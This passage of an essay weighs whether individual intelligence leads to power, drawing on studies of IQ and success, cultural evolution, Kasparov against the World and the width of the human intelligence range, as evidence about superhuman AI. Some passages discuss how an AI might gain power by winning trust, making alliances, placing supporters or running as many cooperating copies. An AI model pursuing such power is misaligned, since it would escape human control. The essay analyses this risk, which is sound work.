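Terviö's data also bear on the difference between test intelligence and the broader ability to achieve goals. Finnish conscripts take a personality test of 218 yes-or-no questions about traits such as self-confidence and the wish to lead. Personality scores rose with earnings much as cognitive scores did, but the correlation between the two was only 0.41. Combining them would predict earnings better than an intelligence test alone.

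### Exceptional achievement

The top 1 percent of the ability range begins at an IQ of about 135 and includes people far above that. Population studies have too few people at the very top to compare them with each other, but the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has enough. The psychologist Julian Stanley began it in 1971 at Johns Hopkins University by giving children of 12 or 13 the SAT, an exam that Americans normally take at about 17 to enter university. Tests for their own age were too easy to show which of them were the most able.

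Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008) followed 1,586 of these children, all in the top 1 percent, for more than 25 years. In *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, they compared those whose highest degrees were at the same level. Within each level, those with higher scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication as adults. This suggests that differences in ability still matter within the top 1 percent.

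*When Lightning Strikes Twice* (Makel et al., 2016) studied an even more selective group of 259 children, whom Duke University had identified as scoring in the top one in 10,000. By age 40, 37 percent of them had doctorates, compared with about 2 percent of American adults. Nine percent of the group held patents.

These children's families had chosen to have them tested, and many of the children went on to take special courses, so their achievements do not come from ability alone. Very high scores did not usually lead to prominent positions. For *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later*, Lubinski, Benbow and Kell (2014) traced 1,650 people from the top 1 percent about four decades after their tests. About 4.1 percent had tenure at a major research university, and 2.3 percent were top executives at well-known or very large companies.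 Both shares are far higher than in the general population, but more than nine in ten of the sample had reached neither position.

In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) found a similar gradient among people who were all extraordinarily good at mathematics. They traced about 4,700 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, between 1981 and 2000. Each extra point scored, out of a possible 42, was associated with 2.6 percent more mathematical publications later in life and 4.5 percent more citations. If those percentages compound, a ten-point lead corresponds to about 30 percent more publications and 55 percent more citations.

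Country of origin also mattered a great deal. Contestants from poor countries later published about a third fewer papers than contestants from rich countries with the same score, so differences in measured talent cannot explain the gap. Many contestants from poor countries probably lacked the universities, money or contacts that a research career requires. Among the contestants, coming from a poor country was associated with a larger drop in output than scoring ten points lower.

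The relationship is even steeper for inventors. About 7 percent of Finnish men with the highest score on a test of visual and spatial reasoning became inventors, compared with under 1 percent of those who scored below the median, according to research cited by Terviö.

The kind of intelligence that tests measure is more likely to matter in research and invention, because the work resembles the tests. A mathematician can prove a theorem without winning votes or commanding an army. Success in these fields shows that differences at the top of the human range can matter, but power usually also depends on other people's cooperation.

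### Business leaders and politicians

*Are CEOs Born Leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) matched the military test results of more than a million Swedish men with records of who later ran a company. The median chief executive of a large company was in the top 17 percent for cognitive ability, equivalent to an IQ of about 114. At least 170,000 of the men therefore scored higher than that, and almost none of them ever ran a large company.

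Chief executives stood out more on several traits combined than on cognitive ability alone. Their cognitive ability was about the same as that of doctors, but they scored about half a standard deviation higher on non-cognitive ability, which psychologists had assessed in an interview at enlistment. On a combination of cognitive ability, non-cognitive ability and height, the median head of a large company was in the top 5 percent of men, a group far larger than the number who get such jobs.

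The main evidence on politicians is *Who Becomes a Politician?* by Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017), who used the same military tests to study Sweden's municipal politicians and members of parliament. Male members of parliament scored about two-thirds of a standard deviation above the average man, an IQ of roughly 110. Mayors scored slightly lower and ordinary councillors lower still, so ability rose with the importance of the office. This agrees with Grace's description of elected representatives as somewhat smarter than the people they represent.

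The researchers also compared politicians with their brothers. The politicians still scored higher on average, so family background does not explain the whole difference. This is better evidence of a causal link than a comparison between strangers, although brothers can differ in ambition, health and many other traits that affect both their test scores and their careers.

Sweden has 349 members of parliament, or roughly one for every 20,000 adults. If winning a seat counts as a one-in-20,000 level of political success, a correlation of 0.3 between IQ and political success would predict an average IQ of about 118 among members. Their actual average is about 110, which fits a correlation of less than 0.2. IQ therefore seems to matter less for political office than for income. This estimate is rough because it treats all adults as if they were competing for seats. Many highly intelligent people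 never stand for election, which lowers the correlation even if they could have won.

Some researchers think high intelligence can make a leader less effective. Simonton proposed in 1985 that followers prefer leaders who are cleverer than they are, but not so clever that their ideas become hard to understand. In his theory, the best level is about 1.2 standard deviations above the group's average. In *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017) tested this with 379 middle managers from international companies. The managers took a short intelligence test, and people who worked with them rated how often they behaved as effective leaders do. Ratings rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and then fell, even after the researchers allowed for personality, age, sex, company and country.

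The ratings measure how managers come across rather than what their teams achieve, so they may underrate the managers with the highest intelligence scores. In Simonton's explanation, the best level of intelligence for a leader also depends on the followers. A leader with an IQ of 135 might be hard for an average group to follow but suit a group of engineers. The limit comes from a failure to communicate, so a very intelligent leader who could explain a plan in terms that followers understood might avoid it.

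## Does human power come from individual intelligence or from groups?

Most human power comes from groups, which store knowledge over generations and let one person direct the work of many. But chimpanzees also live in groups and have no comparable power, so something about individual human minds must also matter.

Grace disputes the usual claim that humans dominate other animals because humans are more intelligent. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Most of what Bob enjoys came from the intelligence of Alice and everyone who lived between them, rather than his own. Bob also has banks and the internet to help him cooperate with strangers, whereas Alice may have only an occasional meeting of several tribes.

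Grace's second example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. It took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann's help. Grace concludes that a machine somewhat cleverer than one person should not be expected to invent better weapons by itself. She also argues that someone twice as clever as anybody else would get a larger share of the technology everyone can already buy, rather than technology that is twice as good.

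The Manhattan Project shows how little one person can add to a very large effort, however able that person is. If von Neumann had done the work of 1,000 ordinary staff, he would have added the equivalent of 1 percent to the workforce and shortened a three-year project by about eleven days. A thousand people like him would have added the equivalent of ten times the original workforce. The example is therefore good evidence about what one superhuman mind could add, but not about what many could.

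### Knowledge that nobody could work out alone

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, author of *The Secret of Our Success*, has developed a much more detailed version of this view. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) argues that no human is nearly clever enough to work out alone how to live in even the simplest foraging society. On King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, winter months average between −25°C and −35°C. The Inuit there survived with layered clothing of caribou skin, snow houses, stone lamps that burned seal fat, and a method of ambushing seals at their breathing holes. Each depended on many details that children learned from their elders.

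In 1845 Sir John Franklin set out for the same region with two ships, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, and every man died, although the Netsilik Inuit had lived there for almost a thousand years. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903. He learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and he and his crew survived. The comparison is imperfect because Franklin had well over a hundred men to feed and Amundsen had six.

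The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland are a better test because the people and the place stayed the same. An epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older people, who knew how to make kayaks, bows and fish spears. The survivors remembered these tools and had ordinary human intelligence and a strong motive to recreate them, but they failed to do so for about forty years, and their population shrank. Around 1862 migrants from Baffin Island brought the tools back. The Polar Inuit adopted them immediately, and their population grew again.

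Boyd and colleagues explain how such knowledge can build up without anybody understanding it. A hunter might copy the shape of one successful man's bow and the sinew binding of another's, and end up with a better bow than either. Accidents also help. In 1824 a Greenlander named Jens Reimer tried to steady his kayak for shooting by attaching a rudder like those on European ships. It worked badly. Younger hunters made crude copies and, out of embarrassment, hid them below the waterline, where they worked better.

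Individual reasoning can do harm. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* repeats Henrich's example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Thorough soaking and toasting make it safe, but the amounts of cyanide that cause slow harm are too small to taste. An intelligent cook who judged each step by its effect on the flavour might drop the steps that remove the cyanide.

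The psychologist Steven Pinker and others defend a rival theory that gives individual intelligence the main role. They argue that humans can reason about cause and effect well enough to invent tools and traps for any environment, and that learning from each other merely spreads the effort of each discovery across many people. Boyd and colleagues reply that if copying only saved effort, it would not help the population adapt. Copiers would do well while rare, but as they spread, more of them would copy other copiers, whose information might be out of date, until copying was no better than learning alone. Culture raises the whole population's success only if it also improves what people know, for example by letting each generation start from the last one's best design.

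Henrich and his colleagues accept that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least at planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds. Their evidence shows that intelligence is not enough for human success, but it doesn't show whether intelligence is necessary.

### How human and ape minds differ

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, compared the minds of apes with those of children too young to have been affected by schooling. They gave 16 kinds of task to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes, such as keeping track of a hidden reward. The social tasks involved learning from a demonstration, communicating, and working out what someone was looking at or trying to do.

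| Average share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration (a social task) | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children matched the chimpanzees on physical tasks and scored twice as high on social ones. If humans simply had more general intelligence than apes, the children should have led by a similar margin on both. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved a special set of skills for learning from other people, and that children use those skills to acquire most of their other skills. They mention another possibility, which is that humans may have a general talent for understanding hidden causes, including other people's thoughts, because the children also did better than the apes on several tasks about causes.

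Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, argue that comparisons like this one cannot separate the effects of evolution from those of upbringing. Only the apes were tested in cages, and the children had spent their lives among people who point at things and hand them over. In an earlier study, two apes raised among people followed pointing about as well as the children did. Tomasello and Call, in *Assessing the Validity of Ape-Human Comparisons*, had already answered similar criticism from another researcher. They say that experiments control for most of these problems, and that captive apes, especially those raised by humans, may have more skills than wild ones.

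The test may also not be sensitive enough to show that two species are equal. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well on it as the apes. The comparison was also between chimpanzees who were ten years old on average and toddlers whose brains had years of growth ahead, so equal scores do not mean that adult humans and adult chimpanzees reason equally well about the physical world.

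### Chimpanzees have groups too

Chimpanzees are evidence that groups are not the whole explanation for human power. They live in groups, learn from each other and have local traditions, but have not built anything like human technology.

Dean, Kendal and colleagues tested this difference directly in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*. They gave groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys and children aged three and four a puzzle box with three stages, each building on the one before and releasing a better reward. One of 33 chimpanzees reached the last stage within 30 hours and no capuchin reached it in 53 hours, while 15 of 35 children reached it within two and a half hours. Watching a trained chimpanzee solve the whole box did not help other chimpanzees much.

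The children copied each other, and the researchers counted 23 cases of direct teaching and 215 gifts of rewards among them. They counted no teaching or gifts among the animals. Every child who reached the last stage had received or used at least one of these forms of help. Dean and colleagues conclude that human culture accumulates because of teaching, imitation and generosity.

*Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* reports a later experiment in which some children reached the last stage without any social help. Almost no chimpanzee had managed this, even in a group. The puzzle box is therefore weaker evidence about culture than it first appeared, but stronger evidence that the individual minds of children and chimpanzees differ.

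Even so, the difference may be one of degree. Horner, a researcher quoted in National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, notes that chimpanzees can imitate and show hints of teaching when they crack nuts. She thinks the data do not prove that chimpanzees lack cumulative culture altogether. She also wonders whether the children, who were playing for stickers, would have shared sweets as readily.

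A difference of degree could still have enormous effects if culture only becomes established above some level of individual ability. *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* gives a theoretical reason to expect such a threshold. When individuals know too little, copying them is not worthwhile, so social learning never becomes established. Social life may also have shaped individual ability. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, propose that our ancestors first developed an unusual social life, cooperating with unrelated people and moving often between camps, and that the mental skills for culture evolved in that setting.

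Much of the disagreement comes from making different comparisons. Grace compares Stone Age people with modern people. Their brains are similar, so accumulated knowledge explains most of the difference in their power. People who worry about AI are usually thinking of the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Both species live in groups, so a difference in minds has to explain why only humans accumulated so much knowledge.

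The AI researcher Francois Chollet had made a version of the Mensa argument about people with exceptional IQs. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. MIRI relies on the comparison with chimpanzees, answering that the same reasoning would let a chimpanzee conclude that nobody can walk on the Moon, because even the smartest chimpanzees do not build rockets.

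MIRI also argues that a single mind can sometimes catch up with accumulated culture. Human players built up their knowledge of the board game Go over many generations, and no person could rediscover it alone. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and surpassed that knowledge after three days of playing against itself. However, a computer can play millions of games of Go in three days because it can simulate the game completely. Nobody can test a kayak or a medicine that way, so the example applies best to knowledge that comes from thinking or simulation.

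An AI may not need to rediscover much. Grace expects AI systems to absorb humanity's written knowledge better than people do. People pass on some unwritten knowledge by example and build some into factories and tools, but AI systems could perhaps learn from those too.

### Authority and trust

Groups give people power as well as knowledge. A modern state, for example, gives some of its members control over the work of millions of others. This is the central point of Patel's essay of May 2026. He argues that Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate and that government gives him a great deal of authority, which his brain alone would not. Patel therefore expects automated companies to outcompete everyone else in the ordinary way, rather than one AI to outthink the world.

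Grace similarly argues that the power people draw from society depends on whether others employ, pay, listen to or elect them. Humans could refuse to do any of this for an AI. If an AI's wages go to its owner, its work may enrich other people without giving the AI any power.

Several of Patel's readers replied that he had shown only that intelligence is not the sole cause of power. One asked whether Trump would achieve more of his goals with ten extra IQ points, and whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. If Trump would achieve more and someone with an IQ of 70 couldn't become president, then intelligence matters alongside charisma, the desire for power and willingness to take risks. Another reader thought ten extra points would have made Trump less effective, because he would have relied less on instinct. The evidence on income and leadership supports the first reader more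 than the second, since people in high positions tend to score somewhat above average, but it can't show how ten extra points would have affected Trump.

Another reply, from one reader, is that an AI could understand both physics and people, whereas a brilliant physicist may be hopeless with people and a gifted politician may have no idea what physics makes possible. The reader added that an AI could run as thousands of cooperating copies.

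Patel's argument explains why a president has so much more power than a professor, but not how someone becomes president. Stalin, Patel's own example, was a cobbler's son who began with no authority and gained control of the Communist Party against better-known rivals. The ability to achieve goals includes skill at winning trust, making alliances and placing supporters in key jobs. An AI that lacked this skill might stay powerless even if it were superb at science. The need for authority would slow down an AI that had the skill, but might not stop it.

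### Do nations gain more from intelligence than individuals?

Patel adds that intelligence may matter more for groups than for their members, so a person's wealth can reflect little of what their intelligence achieved. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him and built a global empire.

Patel takes this idea from the economist Garett Jones, who found that a country's average test score predicts its income much better than a person's score predicts theirs. By Jones's estimates, one extra IQ point goes with about 1 percent higher wages for an individual, while one extra point in a country's average goes with about 6 percent higher income per person. Ten extra points would go with about 10 percent higher wages for the individual and nearly 80 percent higher income per person for the country.

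Jones (2011), in *National IQ and National Productivity*, suggests four ways in which clever people might benefit their neighbours:

- People with higher scores tend to be more patient, so they save more, and their savings pay for investment.
- They cooperate more. Jones compared experiments at different American universities in which students repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with or exploit a partner. Students cooperated 5 to 8 percent more often for each extra 100 points in their university's average SAT score.
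- They are more likely to support policies that help markets work.
- They can run production processes in which one mistake ruins the product.

Through the last mechanism, small differences between individuals can become large differences between groups. Suppose a product needs 20 steps, a different worker does each one, and each worker gets it right with probability *q*. The chance that the product works is *q*²⁰. Raising *q* from 95 to 99 percent raises that chance from 36 to 82 percent, which more than doubles the group's output of working products.

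Critics doubt that test scores cause much of the difference in wealth between countries. Rich countries give children better food, health care and schooling, which raises their scores, so wealth may also cause high scores. Average scores in many countries rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century, far too quickly for genetic change to explain, so living conditions clearly affect them. Good government could also raise both scores and incomes. South Korea is now many times richer than North Korea, although the two were one country until 1945.

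Part of the pattern is also statistical. Luck and personal circumstances weaken the correlation between scores and income among individuals, but they mostly cancel out in national averages. The correlation between averages can therefore be much higher even if clever people don't benefit their neighbours. The larger gain in income per point among countries is better evidence for Jones, provided that higher scores cause it.

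The data are poor as well. Much of this research uses figures that the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen collected, often from small or unrepresentative samples. For some countries without test results, they used the scores of neighbouring countries. Wicherts, Dolan and van der Maas reviewed the studies from sub-Saharan Africa in 2010 and estimated an average IQ of about 82, while Lynn and Vanhanen had put it below 70. They also questioned whether the tests measured the same thing there as in Europe. If each IQ point predicts 6 percent more income, an error of 12 points would double a country's predicted income.

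Jones's figure of 6 percent is therefore unreliable, but his mechanisms do not depend on it. If even some of them work, comparing individuals within one country understates the effect of intelligence, because everyone in the country shares the benefits.

### What makes a small group perform well?

Small groups are easier to study than nations because researchers can choose their members. Woolley and colleagues put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave them varied tasks, including puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation (*Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, 2010). Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, much as individuals do on intelligence tests. A single factor explained about 43 percent of the variation in the groups' results.

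The intelligence of a group's members predicted this factor only weakly. Its correlation was 0.15 with the members' average intelligence and 0.19 with that of the most intelligent member. Groups did better when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and when no one dominated the conversation. If these findings are right, bringing very intelligent people together does not reliably produce a very intelligent group.

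Attempts to confirm these results have had mixed success. *Smart groups of smart people* (Bates and Gupta, 2017) reports three studies with 312 people, in which individual IQ explained about 80 percent of the differences between groups and taking turns in conversation had no effect. Credé and Howardson reanalysed earlier data in the same year and doubted that a general factor existed. But *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Woolley and colleagues, 2021), which combined 22 studies with 1,356 groups, again found a general factor. How well a group worked together predicted its score on that factor better than its members' individual skill did.

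The combined analysis is much larger, but it comes partly from the team that proposed the factor. Individual ability and cooperation both seem to matter, but their relative importance is unsettled. The experiments lasted hours and involved small groups of strangers, so they are weak evidence about armies, companies or governments, which have years to train people and divide up the work.

### Kasparov against the World

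A 1999 chess game is the best-known case of one strong mind beating a large group. Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played online against thousands of people, who voted on each of their moves after four young chess experts made suggestions. Each side had a day per move. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

MIRI takes the game as evidence that human minds combine inefficiently. The World had thousands of times as much brain matter as Kasparov, but its members could only exchange ideas through slow written messages. One person who was somewhat more talented and practised than the others beat them all.

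The game also shows how much the group gained by cooperating. Kasparov's Elo rating was 2,851. If a typical voter's was 1,500, which is only a guess, that voter could have expected to score about one point in 2,400 games against him. Together the voters gave him one of the hardest games of his career. With discussion and expert advice, they played far better than their average member could have alone, though not better than the best player alive.

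A single game is weak evidence, since one of two equal players often wins. Kasparov admitted reading the World's public discussion during play, so he knew what his opponents were planning. He also used accumulated culture, because he had studied centuries of other people's games.

Chess also gives a group few chances to use its numbers. The World could make only one move at a time and started with no more pieces than Kasparov, whereas a real population can do thousands of things at once and keep most of the resources for itself. The game supports the claim that a better mind can beat many weaker ones when the result depends on the quality of each decision, but not that it could win when the other side has more people, money and authority. In 2007, for example, Kasparov tried to run for president of Russia and had to withdraw because his supporters could not rent a hall for the meeting that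 the law required to nominate him.

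## How wide is the range of human intelligence?

Evidence about people covers only the range from the least intelligent ordinary adult to the most intelligent person. If that range is very narrow compared with how much minds could differ, the modest advantages of very clever people are a poor guide to an AI far above them. They are better evidence about AI if the human range is already wide.

### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

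Chollet made his version of the Mensa argument in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He reasoned that if the brain alone determined how well someone solves problems, people with IQs far outside the normal range would lead extraordinary lives, solve problems thought unsolvable, and take over the world. They do not, so he concluded that a superhuman brain in a human body would probably achieve no more today than a clever person does.

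In a passage that Mind Matters (2018) quotes, Chollet also says that someone with an IQ of 170 is no more likely to have a great impact than someone with an IQ of 130. He adds that the physicist Richard Feynman scored 126 and James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, scored 124.

Scores like these are unsurprising even if intelligence helps a lot. On the bell curve, about 45,000 people have an IQ between 120 and 130 for every person above 170, so the larger group would produce most great scientists even if each member had a far smaller chance of becoming one. The claim about 170 and 130 also fits badly with the studies of mathematically gifted children, in which higher scores went with more patents and publications even within the top 1 percent.

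In MIRI's reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky repeats the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's answer, which was to name von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. All three solved problems that had defeated other people. But Yudkowsky mainly argues that even Einstein had an ordinary human brain. It was not 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than other people's, and for biological reasons it could not have contained much complex machinery that other brains lack.

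The biological argument starts from the way sexual reproduction shuffles genes. Suppose a new mental ability needs ten genes working together, and half the population carries each of them. The chance that one person has all ten is

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

If a complex ability depended on several genes and only about one person in a thousand had them all, that person's children would usually lack the ability. Natural selection could hardly favour any of the genes, because almost everyone who carried one would lack some of the others. Complex abilities therefore have to evolve one part at a time, with each part becoming nearly universal before the next one depends on it. Yudkowsky compares people to cars of the same make and model, with the same engine, slightly different sizes and ornaments, and the occasional missing part.

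If he is right, people have the same machinery and differ in how well it works. The differences could still be large. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, a 2017 essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, cites a calculation by the physicist Stephen Hsu that genetic engineering could in principle produce people 100 standard deviations above average in intelligence.

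A simplified example shows how such a figure can arise. Suppose 10,000 genes affect intelligence, each has a better and a worse version, and everyone has an even chance of inheriting the better version of each. The average person has 5,000 better versions, with a standard deviation of

√(10,000 × 1/2 × 1/2) = 50

All but about one person in 1.7 million would have between 4,750 and 5,250 of the 10,000 helpful genes. Somebody with all 10,000 would have 5,000 more than average, which is 100 standard deviations. The benefits of so many genes might not add up in this way, and nobody knows what such a mind would be like. Still, the example shows that existing people can occupy a tiny part of the range that the human design allows, and a machine does not have to use that design.

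Yudkowsky argues that von Neumann's limits are very little evidence about what a mind could do if it had a brain 100 times the size of his and thought a million times faster. Even if such a mind could do enormous things, von Neumann might have been exactly as impressive as he was. For the same reason, his example doesn't prove that the larger mind would be powerful.

Chollet suspected that brains develop problems as they improve, which he thought might explain why people with very high IQs are more likely to have certain mental illnesses. Yudkowsky answered that any biological system breaks down more often outside its usual conditions. Exceptionally clever chimpanzees might also have more neurological disorders, but cleverer animals would still be possible. The link between high IQ and illness is doubtful, since Brown, Wai and Chabris found no harm from high ability in four large samples.

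### How people compare with beginners and random play

If all human brains are nearly the same, an AI might go from the level of a slow learner to that of a genius almost immediately. *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015) calls this argument "superficially plausible". On this view, AI would be "superhuman before you notice it's nearly human", and would not remain at the level of a mediocre employee for years.

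Chess seems to contradict the claim that the human range is narrow. Grace puts the difference between the best and worst human players at about 2,000 Elo points, and the difference between amateur play and random moves at between 400 and 2,800. The human range would then make up between 42 and 83 percent of the distance from random play to the world champion. The estimate for the gap between amateur and random play is very uncertain because it comes from guesses on a question-and-answer website. A lead of 2,000 points, the gap between the best and worst human players, means an expected score 100,000 times the opponent's.

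AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* collects similar examples from other fields. A 1957 study found that the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100. Even in running, where everybody's legs have the same basic design, the fastest people run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners.

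Practice accounts for part of these differences, especially in chess. A beginner and a grandmaster may have started with fairly similar brains, but the grandmaster has spent thousands of hours on the game. The range would be narrower among people with equal training, and AI Impacts accepts that training may matter less for general intelligence than for board games. In a contest between people and AI, however, practised skill counts as much as natural talent, because the AI has to beat human experts regardless of how they became so good.

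### How long AI took to cross the human range

Another way to measure the human range is by how long AI took to cross it. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that this took about 49 years in chess. In 1957, the first complete chess program played at about 800 Elo, the level of a human beginner. In 2006, the program Rybka reached 2,902, above Garry Kasparov's 2,851. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match does not prove that a program is stronger overall. The 49-year estimate relies on early ratings from graphs without clear sources.

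AI took more than 30 years to cross the range of human performance in the board game Go, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). It crossed the range much faster in image recognition. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) covered programs that had five guesses to name the object in a photograph. They took over 14 years to match a person with no training in the categories, but only three more to match a trained one.

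| Task | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner | better than any person | about 49 years |
| Draughts | good amateur | close to the best player ever | about 40 years |
| Go | beginner | better than any person | over 30 years |
| StarCraft | beginner | high professional | about 20 years |
| ImageNet | untrained person | trained person | 3 years |

The times for games support Grace, while the quick crossing on ImageNet looks more like what Yudkowsky's view suggests. But time is an unreliable measure of how wide the range is, because it also depends on researchers' methods and computers. One of Alexander's readers pointed out that early chess programs examined every sequence of moves to a fixed depth. Each extra move multiplies the number of sequences, so computers had to become many times faster to look one move further ahead. A better method could have crossed the same range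 sooner.

The choice of tasks also favours those on which machines take a long time to pass through the human range, because people arrange contests where both sides have a chance. Another reader noted that nobody holds contests between people and computers at compiling spreadsheets. Calculators overtook people at arithmetic so completely that it is easy to forget they once competed closely.

Chess programs kept improving at least as fast after they passed the best human player. They gained about 43 Elo points a year as they rose from 800 to 2,902 in 2006, and about 47 a year from then until July 2020. The best program was then rated 3,558, which is 676 points above the highest rating any person had achieved. This comparison is approximate because programs and people mostly earn their ratings against different opponents, but the best human level was evidently not a natural limit.

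All of these crossings happened by 2020, and most of the programs played only one game. AI Impacts warns that past crossing times are a weaker guide to the future if AI begins to improve in a very different way, for example by improving itself, but it thinks the width of the human range, compared with the space below it, would still be informative.

### Why similar brains might perform so differently

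Alexander had accepted Yudkowsky's view until he saw Grace's data. In his 2017 essay he looked for a way to reconcile the two, because the gap between a mouse and an average person still seemed to him far larger than the one between an average person and Einstein.

Slate Star Codex begins with an explanation from AI Impacts. Each generation acquires new harmful mutations, while natural selection removes some of the old ones. The two processes reach a balance in which harmful mutations persist, and some people always carry more of them than others. Breaking a random part of a machine often makes it much worse, even if the machine was very hard to design and adding a random part would not improve it. In the extreme case, a brain-dead person's brain has nearly the same structure as a healthy one. People with nearly identical brains can therefore differ greatly in intelligence, and we can infer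 little from those differences about how hard it would be to build something better. Slate Star Codex accepts that mutations could cause variation, but finds it strange that the variation looks so large compared with the gap between mice and people.

Another possibility is that chess makes poor use of the brain. Alexander imagines a child whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it runs only Minecraft, a game about building with blocks. To get a calculator, she builds a very slow one out of blocks inside the game. People may play chess in a similarly indirect way, with brains that evolved for other things. Most people cannot multiply two-digit numbers in their heads, although their brains do much harder calculations whenever they catch a ball. If so, the worst players choose moves almost at random because they use hardly any of their brain's power, and the best have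 found a way to use more of it.

Alexander's main objection to this theory was driving. Driving relies on recognising objects and moving among them, which brains evolved to do. If the theory were right, people should all be good at it, and machines should improve quickly from the level of the worst human drivers to that of the best. But when he wrote, self-driving cars seemed to have spent years between those two levels.

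A third explanation is that an AI might seem to be at human level for a long time because it is far above people at some parts of a task and far below them at others. Self-driving cars, for example, already reacted faster than people and never got lost, but they coped badly with ice or animals on the road. Alexander thought this explanation was true but was surprised that an AI's average across the parts of a task fell within the human range so often. How people choose contests would explain some of this, because a machine whose average was far outside that range would not make an interesting opponent.

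Finally, he considered whether the human range might really be enormous. On an invented scale, he gave mice 10 points, chimpanzees 20, a very slow person 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If five years of steady progress took an AI from zero to the level of a chimpanzee, it would need another 45 years to reach Einstein. AI would then spend most of its history within the human range, much as it did in chess.

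Alexander looked for a real measure to replace the invented one and tried the encephalisation quotient, which compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. Mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. Whether the step from mice to chimpanzees or the step from chimpanzees to humans is larger depends on whether one compares differences or ratios. The first step is 2 points and the second is 5, but the first is a fivefold increase and the second only threefold.

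The Mensa argument depends more on how far intelligence could extend above the human range than on how wide that range is. Grace's chess figures and the crossing times compare the human range with the space below it, and AI Impacts explicitly leaves aside how far intelligence could extend above it. A wide human range would make people better evidence about moderately superhuman AI, but it would not place the best person near the limit. Alexander thought a wide range would be a bad sign in one respect. If evolution went so far beyond chimpanzees in so short a time, it may be easy to keep increasing intelligence once the basic design works, as engineers could build a bigger hydrogen bomb by adding more hydrogen.

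### What an AI's IQ score shows

*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* cites research from 2024 in which language models, the systems behind chatbots, scored above the human average on IQ tests. A score in Mensa's top 2 percent would show that a model could solve the test's puzzles better than 98 percent of people, but it would not show much about the model's other abilities. IQ tests therefore don't offer a direct way to place AI on the human scale.

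An IQ test samples a small number of mental tasks. The sample is informative for people because those who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others. That correlation need not hold for an AI. Somebody who could multiply ten-digit numbers instantly would probably be good at other mathematics too, but a pocket calculator is not. Developers can also train a model on many similar puzzles, which would raise its score without improving its judgement or ability to plan.

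The tests also leave out abilities that nearly all adults have, because testing them would not help to rank people. A person who passes Mensa's test can almost certainly recognise a friend, tidy a room and remember a conversation from last week, but an AI with the same score might lack some or all of these abilities.

Strange mistakes are an equally poor guide to what an AI can do. Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition program confidently misidentifies it. Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel's *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that people fall for optical illusions too, and no one doubts their general intelligence because of it. Finding out whether an AI can persuade voters or run a company requires testing it on persuasion or management.

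### Can one scale rank minds?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that any single scale of intelligence could cover people, animals and machines. They use "intelligence" to mean roughly the ability to achieve goals. There are countless goals and environments, and a mind can do well with some and badly with others. Combining these abilities into one number requires deciding how much each counts, and there is no neutral way to decide.

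Suppose one system scores 90 in mathematics and 30 in driving, while another scores 60 and 70. If both scores count equally, the second system leads by 65 to 60. If mathematics counts double, the first leads by 70 to about 63. A claim that an AI is "twice as intelligent as a person" therefore depends on how much each ability counts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect that AI will never resemble a typical person overall, because it will be far ahead in some abilities while still behind in others.

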